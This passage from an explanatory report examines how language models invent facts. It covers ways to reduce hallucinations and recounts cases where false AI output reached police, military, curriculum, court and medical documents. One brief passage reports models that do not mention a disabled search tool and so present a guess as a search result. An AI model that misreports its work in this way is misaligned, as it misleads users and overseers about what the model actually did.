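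### Search, documents, calculators and code

A tool removes one step at which a model can go wrong, but the model can still make errors in the steps before and after it. These made-up examples are about Mr Hale, who lives 12 km from the clinic and takes 1.5 mg of warfarin.

| Tool | Error it can remove | Error it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Calculator or code | Doubling 12 km to get 26 km | Reading 12 as 13 and correctly doubling it to 26 |
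| Unit converter | Turning 12 km into 19 miles | Entering the 12 as miles in the first place |
| Document retrieval | Giving a typical dose instead of his | Copying the dose from last year's prescription |
| Web search | Citing an article that nobody wrote | Citing a real article that doesn't support the claim |

The errors on the right are often harder to spot, because the output now comes with a correct calculation or a working link.

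In tests, tools reduced errors more when they supplied the complete answer. Map tools brought GPT-6 Luna close to a perfect score on the streets of West Lafayette because the map contained every answer. Web search only halved Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate on HalluHard. Even with web search, a model answering questions about legal cases and research has to find the right source, read it correctly and claim no more than it supports.

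In *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, Hintsanen (2026) tested how three older OpenAI models respond when the supplied text is inadequate, using 50 questions in five groups of ten. When the text contained the answer, GPT-4o-mini got all ten questions right. When the text was on the right topic but lacked the answer, as search results often do, the model invented an answer to three of the ten. When two sources contradicted each other, it answered all ten instead of declining, which Hintsanen counts as hallucination.

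In a very small test, telling GPT-4o-mini to abstain when the evidence was insufficient removed all these errors, but the model also abstained on one in ten answerable questions. GPT-3.5-turbo, a weaker model, followed the instruction less reliably. In a separate test of 100 questions with no supporting text, it answered 38 despite being told not to.

Sometimes the tool fails. OpenAI gives its models a task that would normally need a search, disables the search tool, and counts how often the final answer doesn't mention this. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol leaves it out ten times as often as Astra, the newer model. The rates could be 50% and 5%, or 1% and 0.1%, but in either case Astra is much less likely to present a guess as a search result.

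### Semantic entropy

A different approach leaves the model as it is and tries to detect its guesses. One such method uses *semantic entropy*, a measure that Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced in 2023. In 2024 Farquhar and colleagues used it to detect arbitrary wrong answers. The idea is that a model which knows an answer will give it repeatedly, perhaps in different words, while a model that is guessing will give answers with different meanings. The method has three steps:

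1. Ask the model the same question several times.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing.
3. Calculate the entropy of the groups, a measure of how spread out the answers are.

If a share *p* of the answers falls in a given group, the semantic entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*

where the sum runs over all the groups. The table applies it to five constructed answers at a time.

| Five answers to one question | Groups | Semantic entropy |
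|---|---|---|
| 12 km, 12 km, about 12 km, 12,000 m, twelve kilometres | One group of 5 | 0 |
| 12 km, 12 km, 12 km, 12,000 m, 12 miles | Groups of 4 and 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 July, 15 June, 1 January, 8 March, 20 October | Five groups of 1 | 1.61 |
| 12 miles, five times | One group of 5 | 0 |

The answers in the first row need to be grouped by meaning, because a comparison of the text alone would find four different answers. The third row shows the pattern that DeepSeek-V3 produced when asked for Kalai's birthday. Terven and colleagues point out that a method based on agreement can miss a consistent error, as the fourth row shows. It would not flag a model that always places Toronto north of Portland.

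Hintsanen's study measured this blind spot with a related method. A gate scored each answer on agreement between three attempts (*A*), stability when the question was reworded (*P*) and word overlap with the supplied text (*C*), each from 0 to 1. It blocked the answer if

1 − (*A* + *P* + *C*)/3 > 0.55

When sources contradicted each other, GPT-4o-mini still hallucinated in 70% of cases with this gate, picking one source and repeating it consistently. The lowest scores Hintsanen reports for these answers are 0.67, 0.46 and 0.26, which give a value of 0.54, just low enough to pass. The same failure could occur with a clinic's files if a hospital letter and a prescription gave different doses. The gate did not, however, block any answerable questions.

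### Probes and answer selectors

Repeated sampling multiplies the computation needed for every question. A *probe* avoids this by predicting from a model's internal state whether its answer will be right. The small network that Nguyen and colleagues trained on the commit-abstain circuit is a probe. It made the decision to answer or decline more accurate without retraining the model.

Such a predictor may work only on the kind of question it was trained on. Wu, Liu and colleagues tested a *critic*, a second network that learns during training to predict whether an answer will earn a reward. On hard mathematics, which resembled its training, the critic had the lowest calibration error of any method or model in the comparison, 0.061, but on SimpleQA its error was 0.665. The critic was also poor at locating mistakes, since its estimate fell when the model reached a contradiction rather than at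 the earlier step that had caused it.

Terven and colleagues trained an answer selector for the open model Qwen3-14B. The model answered 2,000 trivia questions four times each, and the selector was trained on these 8,000 examples to predict which answers were correct. It then showed only answers whose estimated probability of being correct exceeded a threshold of 0.65 or 0.85. They compared it with a simpler filter, which used the probability the original model gave when asked whether its answer was true, corrected for overconfidence.

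On new questions from the same collection, TriviaQA, the selector let through 30.9% of answers, compared with 20.2% for the filter. Of the answers let through, 14.5% were wrong with the selector and 23.0% with the filter. These figures imply that the selector raised the share of all questions with a right answer from about 16% to 26%, while the share with a wrong answer hardly changed, at about 4.5%.

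On a second set of questions, NQ-Open, the selector beat the filter but, under the stated penalties for errors, scored below a system that always abstained. The grading program may account for part of the shortfall, because it accepted only answers that matched a listed form.

### Instructions that put a price on errors

Developers who can't see inside a commercial model can still change its prompt. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) combined three kinds of instruction in a prompt: a request for a confidence score, a stated payoff of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know", and a list of principles such as not making assumptions without evidence.

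A model that declines every question makes no errors, so Zong and colleagues also required a best guess after each abstention to measure how many right answers the model had withheld. They used PopQA, a question set that emphasizes little-known facts.

| GPT-5 mini's instructions | Questions answered | Wrong among answers | Right answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 53.3% | 99.4% |
| Say "I don't know" when uncertain | 29% | 22.0% | 46.8% |
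| I-CALM | 56.4% | 35.5% | 80.8% |

The plain permission to say "I don't know" removed the most errors but also more than half the right answers. It left Llama-3-8B answering only 0.2% of the questions. I-CALM is a better compromise, though not clearly the best one. If one asks GPT-5 mini for its confidence and keeps the same number of its most confident answers, 32.3% of them are wrong. Averaged over three models, I-CALM separated right answers from wrong ones better than this simpler method did.

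The model was still overconfident. Answering has an average payoff above 0.4 only if the chance of being right is above 70%. So a model that followed the rule perfectly would be wrong in fewer than 30% of its answers, but GPT-5 mini was wrong in 35.5%.

### Training that rewards abstention

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, used a similar scoring rule in training. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several answers to a question and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A right answer scored 1, a wrong one scored −1, and "I don't know" scored *r*, a value they varied. The questions were four-option multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams.

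| Model and reward *r* | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B, untrained | 67.5% | 32.5% | Not offered |
| Qwen-3-4B, *r* = 0.3 | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41.0% |
| Granite-3.3-2B, untrained | 46.8% | 53.2% | Not offered |
| Granite-3.3-2B, *r* = 0 | 15.0% | 6.0% | 78.0% |
| Granite-3.3-2B, *r* = 0.3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |

Training removed about two-thirds of Qwen's wrong answers, but it also removed nearly as many right ones. Granite stopped answering altogether because of the scoring rule. Before training, it was right less than half the time, so answering every question scored −0.06 per question on average. If it could not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, declining every question was the best policy once abstaining carried no penalty.

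Qwen could evidently tell them apart to some extent. At *r* = 0.3 it would have scored 0.35 by answering everything and 0.30 by declining everything, but its mix of answering and declining scored 0.50. The test set had only about 100 questions, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but changes this large are unlikely to be chance.

On open-ended mathematics, rewarding abstention alone had no such effect. Granite almost never wrote "I don't know", so training had almost no such answers to reward. Jha and colleagues therefore first trained it on questions with a random 30% of the answers replaced by "I don't know". Compared with the untrained model, wrong answers then fell from 54% to 26% and right ones from 46% to 35%. Terven and colleagues also trained Qwen3-14B in 12 runs with rewards that penalised errors, and found no consistent gain from any of the variations they compared.

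### Training that rewards honest confidence

Wu, Liu and colleagues first used the open rubric that Kalai and colleagues had proposed for tests as a training reward. The prompt stated a confidence threshold, which set the penalty for wrong answers. This worked badly, because the model, Qwen3-4B, declined to answer about as often whatever the threshold, and too often even when wrong answers carried no penalty.

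They then had the model state a confidence *p* with every answer, and left the decision to show or withhold the answer to a separate rule. The reward was

*R* = 2*pv* − *p*²

where *v* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is *q*, the average reward is 2*pq* − *p*², which is highest when *p* equals *q*. Suppose the model is right 30% of the time on some kind of problem. Claiming 90% confidence earns −0.27 on average, while claiming 30% earns 0.09. The best attainable reward is *q*², so the model also gains by getting more answers right.

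The researchers trained the model on mathematics and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems. Accuracy was 36.1% with ordinary training and 39.5% with the new reward, so the new reward did not make the model less accurate. When a program withheld answers below 50% confidence, it correctly decided whether to give or withhold the answer on 78.2% of problems with the new reward, compared with 38.8% with ordinary training. GPT-5 scored 71.8% on this measure, although it solved far more of the problems.

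Whether the skill carries over to facts matters more here. On SimpleQA, the trained model had the right answer to only 5.8% of the questions. Its share of right decisions about whether to answer rose from 14.2% before training to 54.0%. Wu, Liu and colleagues regard this as proof that calibration is a skill separate from knowledge, but a program that withheld every answer would have scored 94%. The figures imply that the trained model still gave wrong answers with at least 50% confidence on 40% to 46% of the questions, about half as many as before. Its calibration error of 0.459 was close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.451 but well above Grok 4's 0.307, although the paper claims parity with both.

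A variant of the method attaches a confidence to each step of an answer, which would suit a case summary, where a reader needs to know which line is doubtful. Training used only the correctness of the final answer, so Wu, Liu and colleagues had to combine the step confidences into one. Multiplying them hides overconfidence in the individual steps, because ten steps at 80% each give 11% for the whole answer, which looks plausible. Using the lowest step confidence worked better, since it pushes the model to mark its weakest step.

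### Training on the size of numbers

To make training take account of how far off a number is, Zuo, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Numerical Prediction in LLMs via Smooth MMD Alignment*, added a penalty that grows with the distance between digits. If the model is certain of a digit that is *d* away from the correct one, the main part of the penalty is

2(1 − e^(−*d*²/8))

If the correct digit is 5, the penalty is 0.24 for a 6 and 1.73 for a 9. A second part of the method discourages erratic differences between neighbouring digits. The method doesn't make the model decline more questions, and it adds 2% to 3% to training time.

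The gains were small for calculation and large for reading clocks. Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy rose from 55.0% to 57.8% on school word problems and from 51.8% to 53.8% on plain arithmetic. Ministral-3-3B's accuracy on photographs and drawings of clocks rose from 82.4% to 97.6%, and its average error fell from 37 minutes to 8. Accuracy on questions about charts hardly improved, and Zuo and colleagues suggest that the difficulty there is often in reading the value off the chart. A calculator would not correct a misread value either.

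It is less clear that the gains come from teaching the model about size. Using only the main part of the penalty, Zuo and colleagues shuffled the digits so that the penalty no longer reflected the true distances between them. Accuracy on clocks was 68.0% with shuffled digits and 68.6% with the true distances, compared with 46.4% for ordinary training. On word problems, the true distances accounted for about half of a two-point gain.

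The method would not have corrected Mr Hale's dose either. The penalty applies only where the correct next token is a number. In "1.5 mg" the token after the 1 is a decimal point, so a model that skips it and writes 15 incurs no extra penalty at that position. Distance is also the wrong measure for reference numbers, as Zuo and colleagues acknowledge, because a court case number that is off by one refers to a different case.

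### Which explanations the results support

The evidence supports the part of the first explanation about scoring. Telling models how their answers would be scored and rewarding them for abstaining both changed how often they guessed, without giving them any new facts. The part about rare facts is consistent with the small effect of reasoning on recall, and it predicts that search will help most with facts that somebody has written down.

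Scoring cannot be the whole cause, because the same reward led Qwen to answer selectively and Granite to stop answering. In line with the fourth explanation, a reward for abstaining helps only as far as a model can distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Terven and colleagues' selector also supports that explanation, since it found many right answers that the filter had withheld. But the selector failed on NQ-Open and the critic failed on SimpleQA, which suggests that what these methods learn is partly specific to their training questions.

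The results with calculators and written working support the second explanation more strongly than those from number-aware training, where shuffled digits did nearly as well in one test. None of these training methods dealt with family relations, so the third explanation rests on the results for reasoning. If models get most relations right after writing a few lines of working, they can combine the links but often fail to do so in a single step. Better models are therefore more likely to remove relational errors than invented records, because written working can't show a model that a file is incomplete.

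## False facts in police, military, court and policy documents

Organisations that let staff draft with a language model usually require a person to check the text before anyone acts on it. Defenders of this safeguard point out that it is easy to check whether a record exists, and that people who sign documents were responsible for their contents long before chatbots existed. Critics reply that people seldom check a statement that reads well and that nobody has questioned. In the cases below, someone did find the false statements, but often late, and often it was someone outside the organisation that issued them. These cases are a biased sample because they exclude inventions that nobody noticed.

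### A football match that never took place

In October 2025 West Midlands Police had to advise Birmingham's safety advisory group on Aston Villa's home match against the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv, due on 6 November. The group, which includes the council, the police and others, advises on large public events. On 16 October it followed the force's recommendation and advised Aston Villa to give the visiting supporters no tickets. After public criticism, the group's chair asked the force to set out its evidence in writing for another meeting on 24 October.

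According to the force's written report, Maccabi's most recent match in Britain was against West Ham on 9 November 2023, in the group stage of the Europa Conference League. That match never took place. West Ham played at home that evening against the Greek club Olympiacos, in the Europa League. The claim looked as if it had been copied from a fixture list because it gave an opponent, date, competition and stage, but checking a real fixture list would have shown that it was false.

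Sir Andy Cooke, then the chief inspector of police forces in England and Wales, examined the case at the home secretary's request. In a letter of 14 January, *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, Cooke (2026) traces the match to a search with Microsoft Copilot. He relies on one interviewee from the force, who called it "an AI hallucination". The chief constable, Craig Guildford, had told the inspectors that the force did not use AI to prepare the report, and he repeated this to a parliamentary committee on 6 January. In the week of Cooke's letter, Guildford wrote to the committee that the match had come from Copilot. He retired a few days later.

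The force has a dedicated intelligence structure, with people whose job was to catch such errors, but some of the report's material never passed through it. The officer in charge of intelligence for the match took no part in writing the report, and senior officers still approved it. Cooke concludes that the force did not properly validate everything it relied on.

On 23 November *The Sunday Times* questioned other parts of the report after speaking to police in the Netherlands, and by January many news outlets had reported that the West Ham match was fictitious.

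### The other errors in the police report

The match is one of eight inaccuracies from the written report that Cooke lists in his letter. The other seven concern Maccabi's visit to Amsterdam to play Ajax in November 2024, when there was serious disorder. The letter does not support the conclusion that a chatbot got the supporters banned.

| The force's report | What Cooke found |
|---|---|
| 5,000 officers policed the match over several days | The Dutch commanders said 1,200; the force's own records of their briefing said about 2,000 |
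| More than 200 travelling fans had links to the Israeli army | The force ran several sources together and stated the result as fact |
| Some 500 to 600 fans targeted Muslim communities | Fans targeted individuals, not residential communities |
| These fans tore down Palestinian flags | The Dutch police spoke of one flag; official reports record three incidents involving flags |
| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | An official report mentions one alleged assault on one driver |
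| They threw members of the public into the river | Somebody threw one Maccabi supporter into a canal, apparently members of a pro-Palestinian group |
| Several officers suffered injuries | One officer suffered hearing loss |

Cooke links only the West Ham match to AI. As far as anyone has shown, people made the other mistakes, though several resemble mistakes that language models make. The Dutch commanders said they had mentioned 5,000 officers when discussing a match Israel's national team played in Paris. If so, somebody conflated two events by attaching a real figure to the wrong one. The sentence about the river reverses a relational fact by presenting the victim's side as the attackers.

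All seven errors make the disorder in Amsterdam look worse or the Israeli supporters more dangerous. Careless slips would probably have gone in both directions. Cooke attributes the imbalance to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to seek and accept information that fits one's existing view. He judged that it affected both the content of the force's assessments and how strongly officers argued for them. The invented match fits the pattern less well, because a match alone is not evidence of disorder.

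The timing also limits how much the match could have influenced the group. Cooke quotes it from the report of 24 October, eight days after the group gave its advice. Some of that report's errors had already appeared in a letter to the group's chair on 10 October, but Cooke found that the spoken briefing of 16 October did not repeat them. He adds that the commanders would still have had the inaccuracies in mind when they chose their recommendation. The chair had said that the group would treat the written report as a fresh consideration of the issue, so the report could have changed the outcome.

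Without Copilot, the force would probably have recommended the same thing on nearly the same evidence. The invented match mattered more as a sign of how little anyone had checked the report. A disputed account of street violence can survive a careful check because witnesses disagree, but it is easy to verify whether a football match took place. Poor records made the rest harder to check. The force's main source on Amsterdam was an online meeting that nobody recorded, and the officer who attended turned his handwritten notes into an email and then disposed of the notes.

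### A ship's cargo in an intelligence report

A far more dangerous error reportedly reached the US military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 18 September 2026) describes a false intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. CNN relied on four anonymous sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. Other outlets repeated the account without confirming it independently.

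According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, an analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The system combined public information with signals intelligence from classified databases and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it.

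That second step may have done as much harm as the first. Anyone reading an answer in a chat window can see that it came from a chatbot. Once the same claim was laid out as an official report, readers had no visible reason to treat it differently from work that analysts had checked line by line, and military decision-makers are used to relying on documents that look like this one.

US officials were about to have a Chinese ship boarded when they looked more closely at the intelligence report behind the operation, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Armed personnel were getting ready and aircraft were already in the air. The officials called off the operation after finding that an analyst had used a chatbot and that it had got the cargo wrong. One source told CNN that the report was "entirely false" and had "almost started a war",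 though the claim about war is that person's estimate of how China would have reacted.

CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, so outsiders cannot tell whether the chatbot mistook a real item for a nuclear component or invented the component. It is also unclear whether the analyst used a commercial product or a government one. The difference may be small, since a former senior official quoted in Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* described the internal tools as mostly copies of commercial ones.

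If CNN's account is right, people caught the false claim before anyone boarded the ship, but only at the last opportunity, after the analyst and the report's first readers had let it through. A planned boarding gives officials a strong reason to recheck their evidence. Most intelligence reports don't lead directly to an operation, so officials may never have such a reason to recheck a false one, and it can stay in the files and support later assessments.

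### References and a pupil count in curriculum papers

Education Scotland, the national agency for school improvement, produced a set of curriculum papers as evidence for a reform due to reach classrooms from 2028. Brodie Runciman, who lectures in teacher education at the University of Edinburgh, reviewed the papers and found that they cited about 20 books, articles and reports that do not seem to exist. One was *Drama for Change: Empowering Learners Through Performance*, attributed to an author called Francis and dated 2025.

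The *Mail* broke the story in November 2026. The details here come from rewritten versions on a news aggregator, which may contain errors. HeadTopics' *Education Scotland AI Fabricated Sources Curriculum Error* calls the Francis reference logically impossible because 2025 has not happened yet, but that year was already over. The reference is suspect because nobody can find the book.

One paper also put the number of pupils who had studied Higher PE, a physical education course for older pupils, at more than 200,000. In the same summer, fewer than 150,000 pupils sat National 5, Higher and Advanced Higher qualifications in all subjects together. A person or a program could have rejected the PE figure by comparing it with this total, without tracing its source. Such a comparison wouldn't detect a reference to a book that doesn't exist, which somebody has to look up.

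Runciman alerted officials in April. According to HeadTopics' *Education Scotland AI Errors Spark Curriculum Reform Crisis*, the Scottish Government passed his warning to Education Scotland, the agency that had made the errors. The agency corrected the papers and added a note that AI had edited the text. It says it acted promptly, while the opposition Conservatives say ministers dismissed the concerns for seven months.

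The cause of the errors is also disputed. Education Scotland insists that it used AI only for editing and that the tool did not introduce the inaccuracies. Runciman thinks that AI wrote the original content, because the false sources were part of the papers' core evidence. Around 20 references match no real work, which looks much more like a model's output than human carelessness, since a person who garbles a reference usually leaves enough of the title or name to find the original. Models told only to edit can also add material, so both sides could be partly right. Drafts and a record of the prompts would settle the matter.

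The teaching union NASUWT has since demanded a delay to the reform and an investigation into the use of AI, as HeadTopics' *NASUWT Demands Halt to SNP Curriculum Reform Following AI Errors* reports. Separately, the Scottish Government asked the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that advises on education policy, to review the reform, including how the agency developed the new materials.

More than 1,400 teachers and other specialists had reviewed the draft curriculum itself, according to the Scottish Government's *OECD to advise on curriculum implementation*. But teachers reading a draft curriculum mostly judge whether it would work in a classroom, and have little reason to search a library catalogue for sources cited in the background papers. The person who did was a lecturer with an interest in the evidence.

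### Judgments that no court gave

Courts are more likely than most institutions to catch invented records, because each side has a motive to check the other's filings and can search public collections of judgments. In the best-known American case, *Mata v. Avianca*, an injured passenger's lawyers cited six decisions that ChatGPT had made up, and the airline's lawyers could not find them. One of the passenger's lawyers had tried to check the cases by asking ChatGPT whether they were real, and received the answer that they were. In June 2023 the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

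The High Court in London dealt with two such cases together in June 2025. In one, *Ayinde v Haringey*, a barrister relied on five cases that did not exist. When the council's lawyers asked for copies, her side's solicitors dismissed the problem as minor citation errors. The barrister denied having used AI, and the court rejected her account of where the cases had come from. In the other, *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*, 18 of 45 cited cases did not exist, and many of the real ones did not contain the words attributed to them or support the point they were cited for. The solicitor had relied on legal research that his client did with AI tools.

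The court held that lawyers who use AI for research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources. It referred the lawyers in the case to their regulators and warned that more serious cases could lead to contempt of court proceedings. The judges thought guidance to individual lawyers was not enough, and called on the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical measures.

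Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of decisions in which courts have dealt with invented material of this kind. By the end of 2025 it held several hundred, many involving people who had no lawyer. The database can't be used to estimate what share of court filings contain inventions, because it omits accurate filings and those that nobody checked. A rising count could mean that inventions are becoming more common, that opponents are checking filings more carefully, or both.

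An opponent is also a less reliable safeguard than these cases suggest. Someone without a lawyer may not know how to search for a judgment, and a witness's statement about a private event isn't in any public collection. Birmingham's safety advisory group had no opposing party, so nobody had the task of disputing the one assessment its members heard from the police.

### What checkers overlook

Long before language models, psychologists studied *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of looking at the evidence oneself. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had people monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some of them with a computer aid that was usually but not always right. Those without the aid did better. People with the aid missed events it didn't report, and some followed its wrong advice even though fully reliable instruments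 contradicted it.

Someone reviewing a model's draft can make both kinds of mistake. Accepting the invented match is like following wrong advice, and failing to notice that a summary leaves out an allergy is like missing an unannounced event. The comparison with flight is limited, though, because the participants had the correct readings in front of them, while someone reading a finished report usually has to find the evidence.

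Automation bias and confirmation bias are also difficult to separate afterwards. An officer might accept a false statement because a computer produced it or because it suits his case. Confirmation bias is the likelier explanation for most of the police report, because no computer is known to have produced the errors about Amsterdam. The published account of the ship doesn't show which explanation is right. During a war over Iran's nuclear ambitions, a cargo of nuclear components was also the kind of thing analysts were looking for.

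Several governments have agreed that a human must always make decisions on nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* argues that AI in the surrounding systems could still give leaders false confidence in the information they receive. A person with full control of the final decision can then still base it on an error introduced several steps earlier.

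In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) tested experts, who might be expected to spot errors better than police officers or teachers, under conditions that favoured them. They built a system that answers questions about scientific papers and asked scientists to judge its answers about papers they had written. Few readers of a police or policy report will know its subject that well.

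In the first phase, three scientists helped to sort the errors in 68 answers into 20 patterns, which the researchers grouped into seven categories. Expertise mattered in judging, for example, an answer about how engineers had tested a microphone array before putting it into regular use. A developer of language models noted that the answer lacked detail and left out crucial information. The scientist could name the missing test and also saw that the answer misrepresented the order of events.

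Ten more scientists then judged answers about their own papers, first in their own way and then with the list of error patterns. Without the list, they noticed incorrect or incomplete answers. The list appeared to help them find problems they had overlooked, especially subtle hallucinations and false citations. A scientist reading about her own work naturally checks whether the science is right, so she can miss a false citation in an otherwise accurate answer.

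This evidence suggests that experts miss such errors, but it doesn't measure how often. The group had only ten people, and anyone who reads an answer a second time may find more errors, even without a list. A better test would give half the scientists the list and ask the other half only to reread the answer. Still, the finding supports a simple improvement, which is to tell readers to "look up every citation, date and event" instead of "check the text", so that they check the details they tend to skip.

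Busy reviewers are likely to check only a sample of entries, which works less well when few are false. If 20 of the 100 references in a set of papers are invented, a reviewer who looks up five at random has a 68% chance of finding at least one of them, which should prompt her to check the rest. If only one is invented, as when a long report includes one made-up football match, her chance falls to 5%.

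Adding reviewers helps only if they check in different ways. If three reviewers each have an independent 70% chance of catching an error, all three will miss it less than 3% of the time. But if they all judge only whether a sentence sounds plausible, they will tend to miss the same errors, and the third reviewer will add almost nothing. The senior officers who approved the West Midlands report probably judged only whether it sounded plausible, since nobody checked the match against a fixture list.

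### Who should have to check

There are good reasons for the courts' rule that users must verify what a chatbot tells them. The user is often the only person who knows that a statement came from a chatbot, and looking up a judgment or a fixture takes a few minutes. A lawyer also has the training and databases to check, and risks her career if she doesn't. The rule is weakest when the user sees no reason to doubt the chatbot. The lawyer in *Mata* thought he had checked, and the American analyst apparently trusted the chatbot enough to have AI format its conclusion as an official report.

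Making the institution responsible would address some of these failures. Scotland's guidance on AI in schools, which Education Scotland helped to prepare, takes this approach, though it has no statutory force. According to Computer Weekly's *Scottish government publishes AI guidance for schools*, schools and the national education system are responsible for the effects of the AI systems they use and should set up review processes and human oversight. Education Scotland's own experience suggests that endorsing oversight in general does little to ensure that somebody looks up the references in a particular paper.

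Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's early work on AI, also places the duty to check on the institution. Commenting on a different case, in which the US military reportedly overlooked a note that one of its targets was a school, he said there was no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. He also called targeting a neglected profession and said that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill targeting jobs, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. An institution without enough trained people can't do this checking, even if its rules require it.

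Meanwhile, American policy has focused mostly on wider use of AI. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a strategy to give some three million military and civilian staff access to AI models at every level of classification, and promised to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers". Intelligence experts told CNN that different parts of the government use different tools under different safety standards, with no common standard for verifying what the tools produce. Some barriers only cause delay, but one that required a second analyst to check any AI-assisted finding against the original manifest might have stopped the report on the ship before it circulated.

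The West Midlands Police case shows that having the right unit is not enough either, because the force's intelligence structure could not check material that never reached it. A stricter procedure would bar the force from releasing any report until a named person had recorded a source for each factual statement. A careful officer would then have found no source to record for the West Ham match. The procedure would also have exposed some of the human errors, which a rule limited to AI would have missed.

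Others argue that developers should be held responsible for what their models produce, as the privacy organisation noyb does in its complaint over the invented murders. Only the developer can change how often a model invents things, and it seems wasteful to make thousands of users guard separately against the same defect. Developers' warnings about mistakes are lost when somebody copies the text into another document.

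A developer can't know that the answer to a question about football will end up in a police assessment. Blame is also hard to assign when nobody can establish what the tool did. It is unclear which chatbot misidentified the ship's cargo, Education Scotland denies that AI caused its errors, and the barrister in *Ayinde* denied using AI. A claim against a developer would need the prompt and the original output. Institutions could routinely keep both, so holding a developer responsible depends in practice on the institution's records.

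All three positions become harder to apply when software can submit a form or send an email without anyone reading it first. No user can verify the text before it goes out, so a duty to check it would come too late. Whoever gave the software that access has to decide in advance which messages need a person's approval, and the developer has to make sure the software waits for it.

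## False facts in medical, social-care and asylum files

The police and court cases show that invented facts reach official documents, but not how often. In medicine, researchers have counted them, and some of the rates look low. Defenders of the tools cite error rates of one or two sentences in a hundred and add that people make mistakes in records too. Critics reply that treatment and asylum decisions rely on whole documents, which are more likely to contain an error than any single sentence.

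### From one sentence to a whole file

If each sentence has a probability *p* of containing an error, independently of the others, a file of *n* sentences contains at least one error with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

At 1% per sentence, a 50-sentence note has a 39.5% chance of at least one error.

| Error rate per sentence | 10 sentences | 30 sentences | 50 sentences | 200 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
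| 0.1% | 1% | 3% | 5% | 18% |
| 1% | 10% | 26% | 39.5% | 87% |
| 1.47% | 14% | 36% | 52% | 95% |

Errors are probably not independent, because they tend to come in groups. A tool that gets a patient's sex wrong in the first line may write "she" throughout, and a bad telephone line can cause several errors in one conversation and none in the next. Suppose 100 notes of 50 sentences each contain 50 errors in total. If the errors were scattered at random, they would affect about 39 notes, but if they came five to a note, they would affect only ten. The most they could affect is 50, so the formula gives a figure near the top of the possible range.

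When errors cluster in a minority of patients' files, most patients are spared but the rest are worse off. The errors can also be harder to notice, because a wrong "she" that recurs in every paragraph is consistent.

### Notes that doctors checked sentence by sentence

The 1.47% in the table comes from *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, by Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025). They ran 18 experiments with 25 consultations each, most of which were mock appointments with a general practitioner. In nearly all the experiments, GPT-4 wrote the notes from transcripts, with a different prompt or workflow each time.

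The team recruited 50 doctors, and two of them reviewed each note. They checked whether the transcript supported every sentence of the note, and whether the note covered every clinically relevant sentence of the transcript. A senior clinician settled disagreements. An error counted as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

| Type of error | Sentences checked | Sentences with the error | Major errors |
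|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 12,999 in the notes | 191 (1.47%) | 84 (44% of hallucinations) |
| Omission | 49,590 in the transcripts | 1,712 (3.45%) | 286 (16.7% of omissions) |

The 450 notes averaged 29 sentences. If the hallucinations occurred independently, about 35% of the notes would contain at least one and 17% would contain a major one. Those shares could not exceed 42% and 19%, however the hallucinations were distributed among the notes. Hallucinations were more likely than omissions to be major, but the notes had more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations.

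Of the 191 hallucinations, 82 were fabrications and 56 were negations, which deny something established in the consultation. Asgari and colleagues regard the negations as the most worrying. They mostly appeared in the plan, the part of the note that sets out what colleagues and patients should do next. The other hallucinations mixed up topics or supplied a cause the doctor had not given.

The hallucination rate depended heavily on the set-up. With one structured prompt, the model produced nine hallucinations in 25 notes. It produced 54 when the researchers had it extract a list of facts before writing. The overall 1.47% therefore averages good and bad set-ups, and it apparently includes one experiment in which clinicians wrote the notes. In the best set-up, the notes had two major hallucinations and no major omissions.

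That result may be too favourable, because the researchers refined their prompts by testing them repeatedly on the same kind of consultation. All of them worked for Tortus AI, a company with a note-writing product. But they used a 2023 version of GPT-4, and newer models may do better.

### Three commercial AI scribes

An *AI scribe* turns a consultation into a draft note, which the clinician is supposed to read and sign. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes and examined the 565 resulting notes. An AI model searched every note twelve times for errors. Two models from different developers then tried to refute each important candidate error, and a third model decided when they disagreed. Of 5,898 candidates, 618 survived, and 31.3% of the notes contained at least one of these.

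The survivors include most of the errors in Mr Hale's summary:

| Kind of error | What the consultation established | What the note recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Dose | Up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day | 500 mg up to four times a day |
| Drug | Ibuprofen for menstrual cramps | Nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug |
| Test result | HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar, of about 7.7% | 7.0% |
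| Sex | The patient gave his name as John Smith | "A 32-year-old woman" |
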